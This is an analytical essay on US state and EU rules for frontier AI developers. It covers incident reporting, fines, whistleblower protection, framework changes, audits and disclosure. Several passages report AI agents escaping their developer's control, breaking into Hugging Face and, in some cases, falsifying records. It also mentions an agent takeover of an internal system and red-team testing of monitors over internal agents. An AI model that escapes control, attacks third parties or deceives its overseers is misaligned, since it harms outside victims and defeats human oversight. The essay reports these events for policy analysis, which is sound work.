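California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments no later than the model. The summary can be part of a system card. The deadline applies once people outside the company can use the model, unless they are mainly helping to develop or evaluate it. This makes it harder for Google to release an "experimental" model three weeks before its system card.

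The law covers only catastrophic risk, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that encourages delusions in one user after another probably falls outside this definition, however many people it harms in total.

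Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

| Rules | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Outside checks |
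|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois' SB 315 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions |

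California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. New York's law is more precise. Its 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time in New York by delaying its conclusion.

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It was the first state law to require annual independent audits. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law also sets a 72-hour deadline (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

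All three states also call for regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. California and New York set a default of every three months. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule, but a developer in New York needs the state's agreement to do so.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer an accepted way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They also agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

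### Fines, confidentiality and misleading statements

The American fines are small for companies of this size. California can demand up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier invented example, a company lost 10 units by disclosing a problem and 40 if it was exposed, so silence had the lower expected loss if the chance of exposure was below 25%. If each unit is worth $1 million, adding a $1 million fine to the cost of exposure lowers that threshold only to about 24%.

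Confidentiality may have a larger effect. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. If a confidential report costs the company only $2 million, silence is cheaper on average only when the chance of exposure is below about 5%. The state would then learn of more incidents, but the public would see only an annual summary without the companies' names.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, and large developers must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It is not limited to what a company tells officials, so it could cover a half-true account given to reporters. The federal penalties against Cruise did not cover such accounts. But a company that makes no statement cannot break this rule.

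### Changes to frameworks

In California and New York, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This should end revisions with no explanation at all. Zhu found that xAI replaced a numerical limit in its framework in June 2026 without explaining why. If the change was material and xAI relies on that framework to comply with SB 53, it appears to have failed to meet a legal requirement.

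The rule does less to address changes that a developer omits from a long explanation, which were common in Zhu's count. Neither state defines a material change or requires a list of every altered promise. A company could justify a complete rewrite in general terms without mentioning a commitment it had dropped. Fining developers that break their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less.

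### Protection for employees who report risks

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update their directors each quarter on the reports it receives.

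Under SB 53, a company cannot use a contract to stop these employees from going to the attorney general, so an exit agreement as broad as OpenAI's old one would now be partly unlawful. But the law's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. If it did, this part of SB 53 would probably not have protected him.

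Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed the group of employees the law protects. Employees outside that group still have California's general protection for people who report violations of the law. Illinois has added confidential reporting channels and protections for whistleblowers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so they rely on the state's ordinary employment law.

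### Whether the Hugging Face break-in required a report

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

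Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which rules out the first and third. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and escape OpenAI's control, and the law lists both among the ways a catastrophe could happen. But the known damage was far below $1 billion. Even a collapse in the value of OpenAI's shares would not have counted, because the law excludes such losses.

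The remaining part of the definition concerns deception. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found every element of this part uncertain. It was not yet public whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In August, METR and Redwood Research found that some agents had falsified records, which makes deception much easier to argue. The test was also designed to measure hacking, so it probably does not qualify as one designed to elicit deception.

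The remaining element is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without being told to, which suggests that a worse attack is possible. But Arnold and Llerena thought the incident fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and the law does not define how large an increase in risk must be to count as material. SB 53 therefore did not clearly require a report, although the August findings strengthened the case for one.

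California's officials took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. A spokesperson for the office also told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach involving an AI company. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the attack.

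Arnold and Llerena mainly object that officials would need the details of an incident to know whether a developer had to report it. They want developers to report unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act moves in this direction. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

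In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's proposed wording, which covers conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the takeover of OpenAI's own internal system a week earlier. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its unreleased models were while taking credit for restraint. Even so, the change would bind OpenAI in future incidents, when it might prefer to stay silent. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed.

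### What a stock-market listing changes

A company that sells shares to the public must issue a prospectus describing its business and the risks to it, and then file regular reports. American law lets buyers sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Lawsuits over later statements are harder to win, because shareholders generally have to show intent or recklessness.

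Shareholders could sue an AI developer on the same grounds as Alphabet's shareholders did if it told investors that its models could escape a test when one already had. Anthropic is exposed to such claims if any warning in its 2026 prospectus describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

The sums at stake in shareholder suits are far larger than the states' fines. If bad news takes 2% off the value of a $500 billion company, shareholders lose $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation. The prospect of such a loss gives executives a reason to prevent safety failures, but also to hide those that occur. Shareholders usually sue after the share price has dropped, so a failure that never becomes public is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

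Investors' rights also leave gaps that matter for safety. A 2023 SEC rule requires listed companies to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it important to investors. The rule concerns a company's own systems, so it would apply more clearly to a listed company that had been broken into than to the developer whose agents broke in. Before a share sale, rules against promoting the shares give lawyers a legitimate reason to restrict what staff say in public.

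OpenAI reorganised its safety work while preparing for a stock market listing. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), citing the newspaper, reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

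OpenAI then told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for these risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the denial to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment first. Both sides describe much the same division of work and disagree mostly about whether a team still exists.

The timing is the only evidence that OpenAI made the change to please investors. The change also has a practical rationale, because engineers may ignore warnings from a separate team but listen to a specialist who works beside them. In early August, OpenAI slowed development of Astra because of the model's hacking ability, so someone still had the authority to order a delay.

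The effect on disclosure depends on how well Jain can combine the separate findings. If risk work is divided among more teams, leaders could more often miss what one team knows, as happened before the Hugging Face attack. Shareholders could also find it harder to prove that any one executive knew the full extent of a problem.

### Who would control an outsider's report

SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed annual audits from 2030, but the final law left them out. California has since passed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, according to WilmerHale's *California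 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance, from the best current practice to a level, not yet feasible, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, and auditors and companies could publish a shortened or redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but should have no undue influence on the conclusions. These terms do more to protect the auditor's judgement than to ensure that the public sees the full report. Illinois law will set requirements for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

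An embedded assessor would have much the same access as an employee and would usually work in the developer's offices. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive promised a continuing arrangement.

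*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report before publication and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the assessor would keep editorial control and tell readers if a removal affected the conclusions. Under these terms, a developer could not block a report for being unflattering, but it could still refuse to host assessors or decline to renew the arrangement, because the commitments so far are voluntary.

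A proposal for disclosure about models used inside the company would leave developers the most control. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for developers to answer, such as how long a model works without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The developer would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, so it could keep an embarrassing detail from the public, though a regulator might still see it. This matters more if developers keep their strongest models for internal use, as staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed.

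### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Companies' lawyers may write the reports, and a lawyer who expects a lawsuit will include as little as the rules require, which in California is very little. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to demand more detail and to investigate after a serious incident. A useful report on the Hugging Face attack would explain how difficult the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether earlier incidents had given the company warning. Even a guarded report commits a company to one version of events, which investigators can check. Cruise paid a criminal fine because its written report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

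A duty to report problems can also discourage a company from looking for them. SB 53 requires summaries of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a company that assesses less has less to report. The law partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess these risks and to follow those descriptions, but the developers set their own standard. Arnold and Llerena recommend a legal minimum for assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that those that look hardest for problems are not put at a disadvantage. Ezell and Bucknall propose compulsory experiments for a similar purpose.

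Publishing details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a model trying to avoid its developer's controls. The usual answer is to give the details to regulators and publish a summary. A developer that redacts a document SB 53 requires it to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security permits. It must also keep the original for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine.

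Confidential reporting has a drawback too, because officials may lack the expertise or authority to act on what they receive. After OpenAI's announcement in July, researchers outside government, including some at competing companies, quickly identified what the company had left unexplained. They could not have done this if OpenAI had reported only to a state agency. California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual summaries of critical safety incidents in 2027, but they will omit the attack on Hugging Face if the office keeps to its view of the threshold.
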